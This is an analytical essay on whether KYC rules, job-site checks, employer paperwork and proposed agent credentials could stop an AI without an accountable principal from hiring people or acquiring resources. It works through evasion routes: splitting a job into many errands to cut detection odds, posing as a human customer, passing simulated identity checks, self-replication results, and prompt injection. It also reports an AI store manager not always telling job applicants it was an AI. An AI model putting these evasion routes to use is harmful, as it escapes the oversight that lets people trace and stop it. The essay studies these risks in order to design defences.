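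Pol acknowledged that the data are poorly validated and that the findings can't be definitive. The $3 trillion figure is particularly uncertain because criminals hide their finances. World Finance cites a later estimate, from a company that sells software for detecting financial crime, that $750 billion of illicit money passed through the EU's financial system in 2023, a quarter of the global total. That also puts the global total at $3 trillion, but both estimates are rough, so their agreement adds little confidence.

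A more important objection is that the rules could do more than intercept money. They might deter some criminals or make laundering more expensive. But Nazzari and Reuter's 2025 research review, *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?*, found no evidence that laundering is declining or becoming harder or costlier, so it gives Pol's critics little support on this point.

The review did find that the system helps the authorities enforce the law against criminal enterprises. According to Global Anticorruption Blog's summary, *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025), suspicious transaction reports often support US investigations of drug traffickers, people smugglers and others who launder large sums, by adding detail about a suspect's activities or corroborating other evidence.

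This is the benefit that matters most for anonymous commissioning. An investigator looking into an AI's errands needs to learn that one account paid for 20 of them and that its owner doesn't exist, and may not need to recover any money. Pol's 0.1% is therefore not an estimate of p, the chance of detecting a single commission, in the earlier calculations. The evidence in favour of the reports is also limited, since it comes mainly from cases with large sums and human suspects.

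Pol and the reviewers also disagree about why the system performs so badly. Pol thinks the basic design may be at fault and calls blaming banks for misapplying the rules a "convenient fiction". Nazzari and Reuter put much of the blame on execution, saying that rich countries never implemented some of the system's critical elements, major banks repeatedly failed in their duties, and regulators supervised them poorly. If Pol is right, extending KYC to hiring platforms would copy a design that doesn't work, but on the reviewers' account the same checks could do better where firms have reason to take them seriously.

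Banks often have reason not to turn away suspicious customers, because launderers can be profitable. Global Anticorruption Blog notes that virtually every large bank in the US and western Europe has paid fines for laundering violations, and that the fines don't seem to have hurt their share prices. A bank would lose little profit by turning away an AI agent that pays for a few errands, but an AI that had made a fortune by trading would be a much more tempting customer.

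### What AI models could do in 2025

Humans wrote to the company-formation firms under false names. In April 2025, *RepliBench*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested whether AI models could get past an identity check themselves. One task was to pass a simple, simulated KYC check as a person who did not exist.

The models failed it completely, but the best of them had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. The models were good at renting servers through providers' websites and handling cryptocurrency transactions, and had some success at persuading simulated people to give them money. So in early 2025, an AI's easiest way to pay somebody was probably cryptocurrency, which required no identity check.

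Allowing ten attempts is generous, because a model that succeeds only 7% of the time has about an even chance of succeeding at least once if the attempts are independent. That may be good enough for renting a server, where a failed order does little harm, but a bank that sees nine failed applications may be suspicious of the tenth.

The institute concluded that models would face significant barriers to using the ordinary financial system without human helpers. It did not expect the barriers to last. Image generation had improved since the tests, so the institute expected later models to do substantially better on the KYC task.

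The UK AI Security Institute published its next RepliBench results in December 2025, in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covered 11 of the 20 evaluations. By the summer of 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time, up from less than 5% for the best model of early 2023. Models were strongest at the early stages of self-replication, which include getting money and computing power. But the report gives no separate score for the KYC task, so it's unclear whether the institute's prediction came true. The tasks are also simplified, and the institute judged that models were still unlikely to replicate themselves in real conditions.

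The complete failure of April 2025 therefore doesn't show how the models of late 2026 would perform. Anyone who relies on an identity check should probably assume that some of those models could pass a simple one.

*Emerging Technology Horizon Scan 2026*, a June 2026 paper from Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), explores possible futures without making predictions. It describes AI helping criminals to invent identities and open bank accounts with them. It also imagines fake paper trails in which emails, invoices and transaction histories support one another. Investigators usually look for something out of place, but the paper suggests that the warning sign may one day be "suspicious perfection" instead.

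One proposal is to layer controls so that false credibility costs more than a criminal could earn from it. This should work on fraudsters, who want a profit, but it may work less well on a power-seeking AI, which could accept a loss on every identity.

### When the customer's agent is software

The challenge with lawful agents is to let them use an account without losing track of the person responsible. In April 2026 Meow, an American company that offers business accounts through a partner bank, launched a service for AI agents. *AI Agents Can Now Open and Run Your Business Bank Account* (Crawford, 2026) announces that an agent can apply for an account, complete know-your-customer checks, issue cards and pay contractors.

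*How to Open a Business Bank Account with an AI Agent* (Arvanaghi, 2026), a tutorial from the same company, shows that a person still does the crucial part of opening an account. The agent reads the company's founding documents, fills in the application, uploads a photo ID and asks for details of anyone who owns 25% or more of the business. A person then has to accept the legal terms and open a link to a separate identity check, which may require a selfie. When the user reports that the check is done, the agent submits the application. The account is usually ready within 48 hours.

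After that, the protection comes from limits on spending. By default, Meow's agents can request a payment but can't make one without a person's approval. The owner can loosen this by allowing certain kinds of transfer or setting a daily cap. Suppose David allows his agent $200 a day. If each errand costs $25, the agent could pay for eight a day. A misbehaving agent would need 25 days to pay for 200 errands, which would give David more than three weeks to check the bill.

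He might not look, though. Like Zhu and Cai, the FCA's researchers worry that people will approve requests automatically, as they accept cookies on websites. Someone who passes the identity check and then approves every request out of habit is still accountable but provides little supervision.

Some people in finance want banks to identify AI agents as well as customers. *Looking beyond KYC, banks now need to 'know your agent'*, by Gorelov of the consultancy Klaros Group, proposes a procedure modelled on KYC. A bank would establish where an agent came from and who owns it, assess the risks of dealing with it, and keep monitoring what it does. The customer would set the limits of the agent's authority. Gorelov notes that existing US laws on money laundering and sanctions might already require banks to link every agent to a verified customer.

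Gorelov also points out that banks built their fraud detection around human habits. An agent that checks a balance every day and moves money at all hours may trigger fraud alerts even when it is doing what its user asked. If banks adjust their systems to allow this behavior, an AI acting on no one's behalf would stand out less.

According to Biometric Update's *Agentic AI pushes financial sector toward continuous identity*, a paper from the International Monetary Fund warns that AI agents able to make payments expose gaps in know-your-customer (KYC) checks, because the checks rely on a human taking an explicit action. In *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, the chief executive of the Financial Conduct Authority, Rathi (2026), told an industry audience on 24 June that accountability must stay clear as AI systems begin to transact, but he did not propose a separate identity check for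 agents.

In July the FCA's *The Mills Review*, on AI in retail finance, argued against rushing to write rules but called for faster groundwork. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, that groundwork might include a digital identity for the person who grants authority and a separate one for the AI agent, so that a firm can tell who is acting and for whom. The UK does not yet define an agent's identity. A Treasury consultation that closed in October asked who should be liable for payments by AI agents, according to Buckingham Capital Consulting's *FCA regulatory priorities for payment firms 2026*.

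All of these ideas work best on agents that identify themselves as agents. David's agent has every reason to do so, because it acts for a real customer and needs the payment to go through. An AI with no principal would do better to pose as a human customer, and "know your agent" would then add nothing to the KYC check the bank already does. It could still help indirectly, because if lawful agents had a recognised way to identify themselves, a bank would have a better reason to question an account that claims to have a human owner but behaves like software.

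### Checks on computing power and AI models

An AI outside human control needs computers to run on even if it hires no one, so companies that rent out servers could also check who their customers are. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and to report those who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

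The Biden administration left office a year later without making the rule final. On his first day back, President Trump revoked the 2023 order that had called for the reports on AI training. He left in place his own 2021 order, which called for the identity checks on foreign customers.

Even if the rule had taken effect, it would have had a large gap, because the AI's human allies in Karnofsky's scenario rent servers in their own names, and an American ally would have counted as a domestic customer. The rule would have been more useful against an AI with no allies, which would have had to convince the cloud company that it was an American.

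A rented server runs for months, and the provider can switch it off as soon as it learns that the customer's identity is false. This gives checks on server rental an advantage over checks on errands, since a finished errand can no longer be stopped. Monthly billing also gives the provider repeated chances to ask questions.

Companies that sell access to AI models can check their customers too. In April 2025 OpenAI introduced a process for developers to verify their organisation with a government-issued ID, which gives them access to some of its advanced models. Each ID can verify only one organisation every 90 days, so a person with many accounts needs many IDs. Such checks don't apply to models whose weights anyone can download, or to an AI that is already running on its own copy of its weights.

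## Checking who is behind a job offer

An AI that needs someone for more than errands, such as looking after a building for a year, has to offer a job. A job involves more checks than an errand, because an employer deals with tax offices and insurers as well as a bank. But many of those checks happen after the worker is hired, and most of them don't apply if the worker is a contractor.

### What job sites ask

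Advertising a job takes less proof than opening a bank account. On Indeed, one of the largest job sites, a new employer gives a company name, contact details and a job description. Indeed screens the listings and can ask for documents showing that the business exists. LinkedIn marks profiles and job adverts when the person behind them has confirmed their identity or workplace. In September 2025 it began requiring people who add a recruiter or executive title to their profile to verify where they work.

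People often confirm where they work by entering a code sent to their company email address. This makes it hard for a stranger to pose as a recruiter for a well-known firm, but it is a much weaker check on a firm the stranger has just invented, since anyone can buy a web domain for about $10 and create email addresses on it. LinkedIn also accepts government ID, which an AI with no accountable principal would find harder to supply.

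Job sites earn money from employers, so they have a reason to make posting quick. They leave much of the checking to applicants, who may not know what a verification mark covers. A mark for a confirmed workplace means only that the poster controls an email address at the company, not that anyone has checked who owns the company or whether the job exists.

### What it takes to employ somebody

If David's company hires a full-time assistant in the United States, it needs an employer identification number from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency. The application has to name a "responsible party", a human who controls the company, and normally gives that person's tax number. Another company can't fill this role, and the IRS doesn't accept a nominee who only lends a name.

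Within three business days of the assistant's first day, someone must examine documents that prove the assistant's identity and right to work. The examiner does this in person, or over live video if the employer uses E-Verify, the government's online checking system. The examiner also signs a form under penalty of perjury. The employer also registers with the state, insures the assistant against accidents at work and runs a payroll.

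Most of this falls away if the assistant is an independent contractor.

| Step in the US | Employee | Independent contractor |
|---|---|---|
| Tax number for the hirer | Required, with a named human being | Often unnecessary for a person buying a single job |
| Right-to-work form | The hirer examines documents and signs | None |
| Tax on wages | The hirer withholds it and files regular returns | The worker usually pays it |
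| Unemployment and accident insurance | The hirer usually pays for both | Usually none |
| Yearly report to the IRS | One for every employee | From 2026, generally only if a business pays the worker $2,000 or more |

A business that pays $25 an errand could hire the same contractor 79 times in a year without reaching the $2,000 reporting threshold. Someone who buys an errand for private purposes, as David did with his Pepsi, doesn't have to file the report.

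Two of the steps for employees, naming the responsible party and examining the documents, are meant to involve a human. Software can do most of the rest, and many small firms already use a payroll program for it. A stolen identity might be enough to name a responsible party, because the IRS's online form requires a name and a number but doesn't check the person's face. An AI could also hire a stranger to examine the documents, because an employer can appoint almost any adult to do it.

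The right-to-work check also doesn't help workers verify an employer, because they hand over a passport or similar papers while the employer doesn't have to prove anything to them. A fake employer can use the form as an excuse to collect identity documents.

A fraudulent employer can also skip this procedure, since no official has to approve the assistant's first day of work. The omission might come to light months later, when the assistant gets no tax statement in January, or claims unemployment benefit and the state has no record of the employer. An errand would be long finished by then, but an inspector could still visit a shop or warehouse that has to stay open.

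An AI could avoid the paperwork by paying a staffing agency or an "employer of record", a company that legally employs workers on a client's behalf. The agency would run the payroll and sign the forms, but it would also want to know who was paying its invoices. It has more reason than a job site to check carefully, because it owes the wages if the client disappears.

### Licences for recruiters

Some countries license people who recruit for others. In Singapore, an employment agency must get a licence from the Ministry of Manpower, provide a financial guarantee and register its recruiters. Jobseekers can look up an agency in a public directory.

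Britain dropped its general licence for employment agencies in the 1990s. In 2004, after at least 21 Chinese cockle pickers drowned in Morecambe Bay, Parliament brought licensing back for businesses that supply workers to farms, food processors and shellfish gatherers. Applicants must name the person who manages the business day to day, and inspectors consider whether that person is fit to manage it. The United States has no general federal licence, although some states and cities have their own.

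Philippine officials also normally verify a foreign employer's papers and the terms of the job before a licensed agency can recruit Filipinos for it. This comes closest to the check needed to stop people from commissioning work anonymously, because someone other than the worker looks at the employer before the work starts. But the process is slow and would make little sense for a two-hour errand.

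Licensing would rarely affect an AI that recruits directly, since a business hiring for itself normally needs no recruiter's licence. It would matter more if the AI used an agency, because the agency could lose its licence.

### Andon Market

The fullest example of an AI hiring employees comes from Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco that opened in spring 2026. Andon Labs, a startup that tests how AI agents perform in real businesses, put an agent called Luna in charge and told it to make a profit. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Luna ran on Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.6 and had a corporate card, internet access, a phone line, email and the shop's security camera feeds.

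Luna chose the stock, prices, opening hours and decor, and worked out that it needed people. According to the company's launch post, quoted in Blooloop's *Andon Market*, a shop needs someone to paint the walls and prevent theft, and general-purpose robots can't do this yet. Luna advertised on Indeed, interviewed applicants by phone and offered some of them work after one call of five to 15 minutes. It turned down computer science students because they had no retail experience. The founders told Good Morning America that they watched the hiring without intervening, even when Luna rejected people they thought would suit the job.

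Luna hired two full-time workers. One of them, Felix Johnson, negotiated his pay with Luna from $21 to $24 an hour, according to *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles*, a Bloomberg News report in Accounting Today.

Luna didn't always tell applicants that it was an AI, though Andon Labs says on its website that Luna did when asked directly. Luna reasoned that mentioning this in the advert would confuse candidates and put off good ones. Whether the law should require an AI to disclose itself is a separate question from whether the employer is real. An applicant who looked up Andon Labs would have found a real company but might still not have known that an AI was conducting the interview.

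Luna's owner, Andon Labs, supplied nearly everything that required a legal identity. It obtained the permits and signed the three-year lease at $7,500 a month, a commitment of $270,000. It also gave Luna a budget of $100,000. Andon Labs is the workers' legal employer, guarantees their pay and handles personnel problems, such as deciding what to pay someone whose shift Luna has suddenly cancelled.

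The founders have sometimes described Luna as more independent than this. Lukas Petersson told USA Today that Luna had "full autonomy" apart from the lease, but Moneywise reports that Andon's staff still approve significant purchases. In an interview with Sherwood News, Luna named a person who handles certain approvals and said it takes major decisions to a board. Luna's account is weak evidence, but it fits what Andon's staff have disclosed.

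The owners were also involved in the shop's first dismissal, which Andon Labs announced in August. A worker had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it, so the company asked it to search its memory for the policy and reassess the worker. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Petersson thought a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

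Most of what reporters know about Luna comes from Andon Labs, which makes money by testing AI agents and so benefits from attention to the experiment. But the admission that Luna forgot its own policy makes the product look bad, and journalists have met the staff. The case is good evidence that an AI in early 2026 could recruit people for ordinary shop work, but it provides no evidence that an AI could become an employer by itself, because Luna didn't have to do that.

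Without Andon Labs, Luna would have had no lease, no corporate card and nobody to employ the staff, but it might still have got the walls painted. Luna found painters on Yelp, a site that lists local businesses, gave them instructions by phone and paid them when they had finished. It used another contractor for the furniture and shelves. For these jobs it needed a phone number and a way to pay, and nobody had to register as an employer. Its main difficulty was a simple mistake: it once picked a painter in Afghanistan, apparently after making an error in a location menu.

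Andon Labs later opened a café in Stockholm managed by an agent called Mona, which ran on Google's Gemini. Euronews (2026) reported that Mona advertised for baristas on Indeed and LinkedIn and interviewed applicants by phone. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, Petersson said the café had passed an inspection by Sweden's labour authorities. An inspector could therefore visit the premises and deal with a company that was responsible for them.

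Mona also obtained a permit for outdoor seating through a police website that did not require BankID, the electronic identity issued by Swedish banks. The police returned its first application, which included a sketch of a street Mona had never seen. The programmer Simon Willison quotes this episode in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026) and objects that such experiments take up the time of people who never agreed to them. He wants a human operator to approve any action that affects outsiders. Under that rule, a person would have to approve every job advert an agent posts, but only agents whose owners follow the rule would be covered.

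A photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* shows that by December, a screen in the San Francisco shop listed Luna's model as Claude Fable 5.2. A change of model like that could alter how a manager behaves overnight. A worker with a complaint needs a more permanent party to take it to, and a legal employer is one.

### How often fake employers succeed

Human fraudsters have been testing these checks for years. Americans reported losing $501 million to job scams and fake employment agencies in 2024, up from $90 million in 2020, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The number of reports nearly tripled in that time. Many victims never report a scam, so true losses are probably higher.

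Much of the recent growth came from "task scams", in which victims complete simple online jobs, see their earnings rise on a screen and then have to deposit money to withdraw them. The FTC received about 20,000 reports of task scams in the first half of 2024, compared with 5,000 in all of 2023. The scams typically begin with an unexpected text or WhatsApp message, which lets the fraudster bypass a job site's checks, a form of displacement.

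Strict licensing doesn't solve this. Singapore's police recorded 9,043 job scams in 2024, with losses of at least S$156 million, or about S$26 per resident. The American figure is about $1.50. The comparison is rough, because Singaporeans may be more likely to report a scam, and Singapore's figure counts police cases while the American one counts consumer complaints. But these figures give little sign that licensing agencies keeps fake recruiters away. Many of them operate from abroad and never apply for a licence.

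These figures show that many fake employers still reach people, whether through job sites or some other way, but they don't give a failure rate for employer checks. Calculating one would require knowing how many fake employers tried to post a job and how many the sites turned away.

They may also make the checks look more effective than they would be against an AI. People report a job scam when they lose money or don't get paid. An AI that wants work done can pay promptly, and its workers would have no reason to complain. Complaints are one of the main ways job sites learn about a bad employer, so a fake employer who pays could last much longer than one who steals.

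Reshipping scams are a closer match to what such an AI would do. Criminals advertise for "logistics assistants" to work from home, receiving parcels and posting them on, often abroad. The goods were bought with stolen card details, which the worker often doesn't know. The criminals get physical work out of people who have never met them, using little more than a plausible advert and a website. They often drop the worker before the first month's wages are due, which creates an angry witness, but an AI with a budget could avoid this by paying the wages.

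Some fake recruiters want access to the applicant's current employer. In December 2024 the FBI described how North Korean hackers stole $308 million from the Japanese cryptocurrency exchange DMM Bitcoin. One of them posed as a recruiter on LinkedIn and sent malicious code, disguised as a pre-employment test, to an employee of a company that supplied the exchange's wallet software. Even someone who worked in the industry had no easy way to tell that the job was fake. An AI that can hold a phone interview, as Luna did, could pose as a recruiter to many people at once.

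### Whether the manager is a real person

Employers have lately become more suspicious of applicants than applicants are of them. The Markup (2026), a news organisation, received more than 400 applications within 12 hours of advertising a job. Many looked false. The same phone numbers and email addresses appeared under different names, and in at least one case two entirely different CVs shared a name, address and phone number. Some employers now ask remote applicants to show ID on camera, partly because North Korean workers have taken remote jobs under other people's names.

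A worker could run the same checks on an employer. But The Markup's editor found the duplicates by comparing hundreds of applications, and a jobseeker sees one employer at a time. A job site is better placed to notice that six companies share a phone number.

Workers could also ask to see the manager on a live video call, which would have been a useful test a few years ago but is now poor evidence of who the manager is. In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup paid out about $25 million after a video call in which the chief financial officer and other colleagues were all AI-generated fakes. A new employee is also at a disadvantage because they don't yet know what the manager looks like.

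Calling back on a known number works better. An Arup employee could ring the finance chief's office through the company switchboard. But someone who has just started working for an unknown firm has only the contact details the firm supplied, so the call may reach the impostor again. The worker would need an independent source, such as a company register, but the earlier experiments with shell companies suggest that a registered company may have nobody identifiable behind it.

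Many remote workers get their instructions only as text, so they have no face or voice to check. At Andon Market, Luna talks to the staff through Slack, a workplace messaging service. The staff might not have been able to tell from the messages alone whether a person was writing them if Andon Labs had not told them. Fraudsters already exploit written instructions in offices. In business email compromise, criminals typically impersonate a boss or a supplier by email and ask for a payment. The FBI received reports of about $2.8 billion in losses from this fraud in 2024.

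When managers communicate in writing, an employer can verify their accounts by tying each login to a person on the payroll and requiring a physical security key. These checks make it harder for an outsider to pose as a manager, but they can't establish who composed a message. A manager who passed every check can later relay an AI's instructions or let the AI answer messages.

Checking whether a recruiter is human would also give the wrong result in some cases. It would reject Luna, whose owner is known and answers for it, and accept a human recruiter working for an AI with no accountable principal. The worker would do better to find out which company owes the wages and speak to somebody there, as Johnson can at Andon Labs. The worker in the TaskRabbit test asked only whether the customer was a robot, and the customer lied.

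### Turning a job into errands

Verification works best for long-term jobs. An employer who needs the same people at the same address every week has to maintain a payroll, insurance and usually a lease, and each of these gives another organisation a reason to ask who is in charge. An AI without a principal would need either a borrowed identity that could hold up to those questions for months or a human ally willing to sign. Little of this applies to a one-off task, where the only checks are usually those on the payment or the platform.

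An AI could try to get lasting work done through one-off tasks. Suppose it needs somebody at a building 250 days a year and commissions a different stranger for each day. It avoids becoming an employer, but it now has 250 commissions instead of one. If each independently carries a 0.1% chance of detection, the chance of at least one detection is about 22%. At 1% each, it is about 92%. The AI also has to give 250 strangers a way into the building.

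Using the same contractor every day would involve fewer strangers, but that person would have months to notice that nobody ever visits. The arrangement might also break the law. California, for example, presumes that a worker is an employee unless the hirer can show, among other things, that the worker is free from the hirer's control and does work outside its usual business. A contractor who is hurt on the job, or who wants unemployment benefits when it ends, has a reason to ask the state to investigate, and the state would then want the employer's name.

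## Identity credentials for AI agents and proof of personhood

When an AI agent books a courier, the courier company has no easy way to confirm whom the agent works for. An agent credential is a digital record that ties an agent to its principal and limits what the agent may do. It would let the company check whom the agent represents. Agent credentials are for requesters openly identified as software, whereas banks and tax offices designed their checks for people and companies.

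### One credential from issue to revocation

Suppose David's laptop is ready at a repair shop in Barcelona, and he wants his agent to hire a courier to bring it to his office. The agent first needs a credential from an issuer, which might be David's bank, a government registry or the company that supplies the agent.

The issuer first verifies David's identity, either by checking his passport and face or by relying on a check his bank has already made. If the issuer accepts the wrong name, an investigator who later traces the agent will find only that name.

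Next, the issuer binds an identifier to the agent. The agent's software generates two linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that anyone may see. Whoever has the private key can sign a message with it, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the signature is genuine. The issuer gives the agent a serial number, say 4471, and records the public key and David's name beside it.

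The issuer then adds David's limits, which allow Agent 4471 to hire couriers in Barcelona for up to $40 a job until midnight on Friday. Finally, the issuer signs the whole record with its private key, so if someone changed $40 to $4,000, the signature would no longer match.

When the agent places its order, it sends the courier platform the credential. The platform checks the issuer's signature and the expiry date, and confirms that a $25 delivery is within the limits. To check that the agent hasn't copied another agent's credential, the platform also sends a random number for it to sign. Only software that can use 4471's private key will pass.

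On Thursday, David notices three deliveries he didn't want. He tells the issuer, which adds credential 4471 to its revocation list. A platform that checks the list before each order will refuse the agent immediately, but one that downloads the list once a day may keep accepting its orders for up to 24 hours. Issuers can shorten this delay by making credentials expire after an hour and renewing them automatically.

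The spending limit is also weak because it applies to each job separately, so a ceiling of $40 permits 200 errands at $25 each. A weekly limit of $100 would stop the agent after four, but a courier platform can't see what the agent has spent elsewhere. The issuer or the bank would have to keep a running total, and the platform would have to ask for it before accepting an order.

David's agent may also delegate part of the work to a cheaper agent, such as comparing prices. It can give this helper a separate credential for looking up couriers but not hiring one. This is safe only if no agent in the chain can pass on authority it doesn't have, and the platform can trace the signatures back to David.

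### From a research proposal to unfinished standards

Alan Chan and colleagues made an early case for such records in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024). They observed that people might not know whom to investigate after an incident, or whom to contact to shut down a malfunctioning system. They proposed giving an ID to each running instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, and attaching information that others could consult before dealing with it. They thought the case for IDs was strongest for systems that could greatly affect the world, for example by making payments or contacting people.

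In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), Tobin South and colleagues showed how to build much of this from existing login technology. They extended OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards behind "Log in with Google" buttons. One token identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and a third records what the user has authorised the agent to do. If David gives the agent his password, the platform can't tell from its records which of them acted. With separate tokens, the platform can see that the agent placed the order, and David can revoke the agent's access without changing his login.

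By 2026 the idea had wide support. In May, Singapore hosted a meeting of AI companies, academics and government safety institutes, which led to ten principles for managing the risks of agents. One principle, traceable identity, calls for unique, verifiable identifiers and for limited-scope credentials that expire after a set time and that the agent can't pass on. These should let businesses check which agent they are dealing with, investigators attribute actions, and someone intervene if an agent malfunctions.

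The Singapore principle is guidance rather than law. Under it, organisations should also decide in advance what happens to an agent's credentials when the agent is still active after the session in which a user authorised it. An agent that keeps running after everyone has forgotten about it could become an AI with no accountable principal.

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities. Another 45.6% run agents on shared access keys, so even the organisation may struggle to tell which agent did what.

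Otsuka and colleagues also reviewed ten standards and official documents in April 2026 and found none that covered a credential's full life cycle. The most mature technology proves which running program is connecting to a service. OAuth can handle a single delegation, from David to his agent, but has no settled way to verify a longer chain. The gap is therefore in tracing authority back to a person, which an investigator would need most.

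Official work on the problem was at an early stage. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had launched an initiative on agent standards in February, and its cybersecurity centre had published a concept paper on agent identity that listed five areas of work but gave engineers no instructions. Contributors to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, had submitted a draft that combined existing standards into a system for agents, but they had not yet written its security sections.

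Some companies have adopted partial measures. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs the requests it sends to websites, so a site can confirm that they came from the agent. The signature doesn't identify the user, but an investigator could ask OpenAI who the user is.

Governments could also give AI agents digital IDs like those they already issue to citizens and companies. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) found in November that no national digital ID framework in force covered AI agents. Vietnam had a draft law that would give software an electronic identity linked to its owner, Estonia was testing ID codes for AI, and Singapore was considering a national registry of agents.

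### Two ways to make credentials compulsory

A voluntary credential does little to stop an AI agent that would rather stay anonymous. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, expect market demand for credentials but give several reasons why it won't be enough. An AI may lie about its identity. In some transactions, the buyer and seller both prefer anonymity. Other businesses avoid checking because checks cost money and because they can't be blamed for what they never asked about. A hiring platform that earns a fee on every job would be tempted to do the same.

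Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which people own and AI systems run. An A-corp could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Its owners would give a private key to an AI manager, which could issue narrower permissions to other agents. The law would treat anything signed with these credentials as the A-corp's act, so the company couldn't escape liability by blaming a rogue agent.

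A national registry would record each A-corp's owners and public keys. Arbel and colleagues argue that the law should eventually require any AI agent that deals with the public to act through a registered A-corp, and require businesses to verify the registration. A business that failed to check could share liability for harm the agent caused. They also describe a lighter version that would apply only in high-risk fields such as finance and health care.

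In David's case, the agent would order the delivery in the name of an A-corp that David owns. The courier platform would see the A-corp's number but normally not David's name. Arbel and colleagues compare this to paying by card, where the shop sees a valid card and the bank knows whose it is. Investigators could still obtain David's name. However, the proposal requires owners to identify themselves when they form an A-corp, and requires changes of ownership to be recorded publicly, as with land. If the public can search those records, a curious courier could look David up.

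Blycha and colleagues describe the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), which could start without a new law. Each organisation would refuse to deal with unregistered agents, much as a bank refuses customers who won't identify themselves. Registration would tie the agent to an identified person or company and to a machine-readable statement of its authority. A separate program that the agent can't control would check that each important action is within that authority before it happens. If David's agent tried to spend $60 on a courier without authority, the program could block the order or refer it to David.

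AULA's public register contains no names. The registrar knows that David is behind the agent, so it can stop him from registering again after a revocation. The courier platform learns David's name from what the agent presents, and can check the agent's authority against the register. If the two have never dealt with each other, the agent may also show proof of David's identity from the registrar or a digital ID provider.

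The platform would normally learn the principal's name under AULA but not under the A-corp proposal. An investigator could find it under either. Neither design guarantees that the courier at David's door would know the name, because that depends on what the platform tells its workers.

The A-corp proposal would reach businesses that would prefer not to ask, but a legislature has to pass it, and other countries may not follow. AULA can begin with a single company's policy, but if nine out of ten platforms refused unregistered agents, an AI looking for a courier could still hire one through the tenth. Blycha and colleagues expect AULA to reduce harm more as the share of registered agents rises. That seems reasonable for ordinary accidents, but an AI that can choose where to hire may be hindered very little until almost every platform requires registration.

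There is also little evidence yet of how well either design would work. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that AULA's ability to prevent certain failures is a design claim that still needs a formal specification and a threat model. Researchers are comparing AULA with existing controls in simulations on a supercomputer but have not published the results. The other design, A-corps, depends on a registry that doesn't exist.

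Both designs would also admit a misaligned agent whose owner is real but inattentive. A-corps would even let the agent accumulate its own money. To the objection that this could help an AI prepare to turn against people, Arbel and colleagues reply that the AI would acquire its resources where authorities can see and confiscate them, and that an AI with a lawful way to pursue its goals has less reason to break the rules. But a court can confiscate the money only if someone has noticed the problem, and by then the AI may have already paid for the work it needed.

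### Copies, memory and conduct

A passport works partly because its holder has one body and one face. An AI model is a file that anyone with access can copy, and thousands of copies can run at once. If an agent's private key is also stored in an ordinary file, each copy can sign as the same agent, and a courier platform can't tell them apart. One remedy is to keep the key inside a chip that signs messages but never releases the key.

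AULA requires each copy to have its own registration, linked to that of the agent that created it. Blycha and colleagues explain the need for this with an October 2026 experiment by Anthropic, in which an openly available model spread to all eight machines in a small network in four of five trials. The researchers had made the machines trivially easy to break into. Registration would not have stopped the copying, but it could make it harder for the copies to buy computing power or sell their work afterwards, because they would have no valid credential to show businesses that demanded one.

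In Arbel and colleagues' design, whoever signs with the A-corp's key acts for the A-corp, whether that is one agent or 17, so nobody has to count the copies. This is probably good enough for hiring. The courier needs someone to be responsible for the bill and any injury, but doesn't need to know how many programs took part in the order.

Another problem is that an agent may remember nothing from one session to the next, as Otsuka and colleagues note. If the police ask David's agent on Monday why it hired a courier on Friday, it may have no record of the hire and could invent an explanation. Investigators can link Friday's agent to Monday's through the key both used and the signed orders the platform kept, so they depend on businesses saving those orders.

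A valid credential does not predict how an agent will behave. The same model can respond differently to the same request, and a web page can contain hidden instructions that redirect the agent, an attack known as prompt injection. The credential would remain valid throughout, and the platform would see nothing wrong until the agent broke one of its limits.

An agent might also give the credential away. Cass, which gave its passwords to someone posing as an engineer, could presumably have done the same with a private key. NVIDIA's OpenShell, a system for running agents in isolation, reduces this risk by giving the agent a placeholder instead of the real credential. A supervising program substitutes the real one only when the agent contacts an approved service. This protects David if he runs his agent on such a system, but a courier platform may not know whether he does.

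Spending limits and permitted categories still hold when an agent exceeds its user's instructions, but they are less useful against a harmful plan made up of cheap, ordinary errands. An agent with a credential for van hire up to $200 could rent the van in Krook's imagined bank robbery, since neither the platform nor the issuer would know what the van was for.

### An AI that poses as a human customer

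The main objection to agent credentials, as to banks' "know your agent" checks, is that a rogue AI can pose as a human customer. Arbel and colleagues' A-corp proposal deliberately leaves this route open by adding no new identity checks for people acting for themselves. AULA's refusal rule likewise works only if the business realises it is dealing with an agent. Blycha and colleagues accept that a participant with enough means and motive can still operate outside the system, though at a higher cost.

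Platforms can partly address this by requiring a credential for every order that arrives through an API. An AI without a credential would then have to use the website and pass any anti-bot tests there. This would slow it down, and a weak agent might fail, as Cass did when it tried to buy paperclips. But an AI capable enough to plan a takeover could probably still place orders through the website.

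A platform could also look for customers who behave like software. Suppose it has 100,000 supposedly human customers, of whom ten are AIs with no principal. A detector that catches nine of the ten AIs and wrongly flags 1% of the people would flag nine AIs and about 1,000 people. These rates are invented, but almost any detector would flag mostly people when so few customers are AIs. The platform couldn't reasonably ban everyone flagged, but it could ask them all for identification. The AIs would then face the same identity check as a human customer.

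Agent credentials can keep out a rogue AI only if human customers also have to prove that they are people. If anyone can hire a courier with just an email address and a working payment method, the AI can too. A platform would therefore have to require every new customer to present either an agent credential or proof of personhood.

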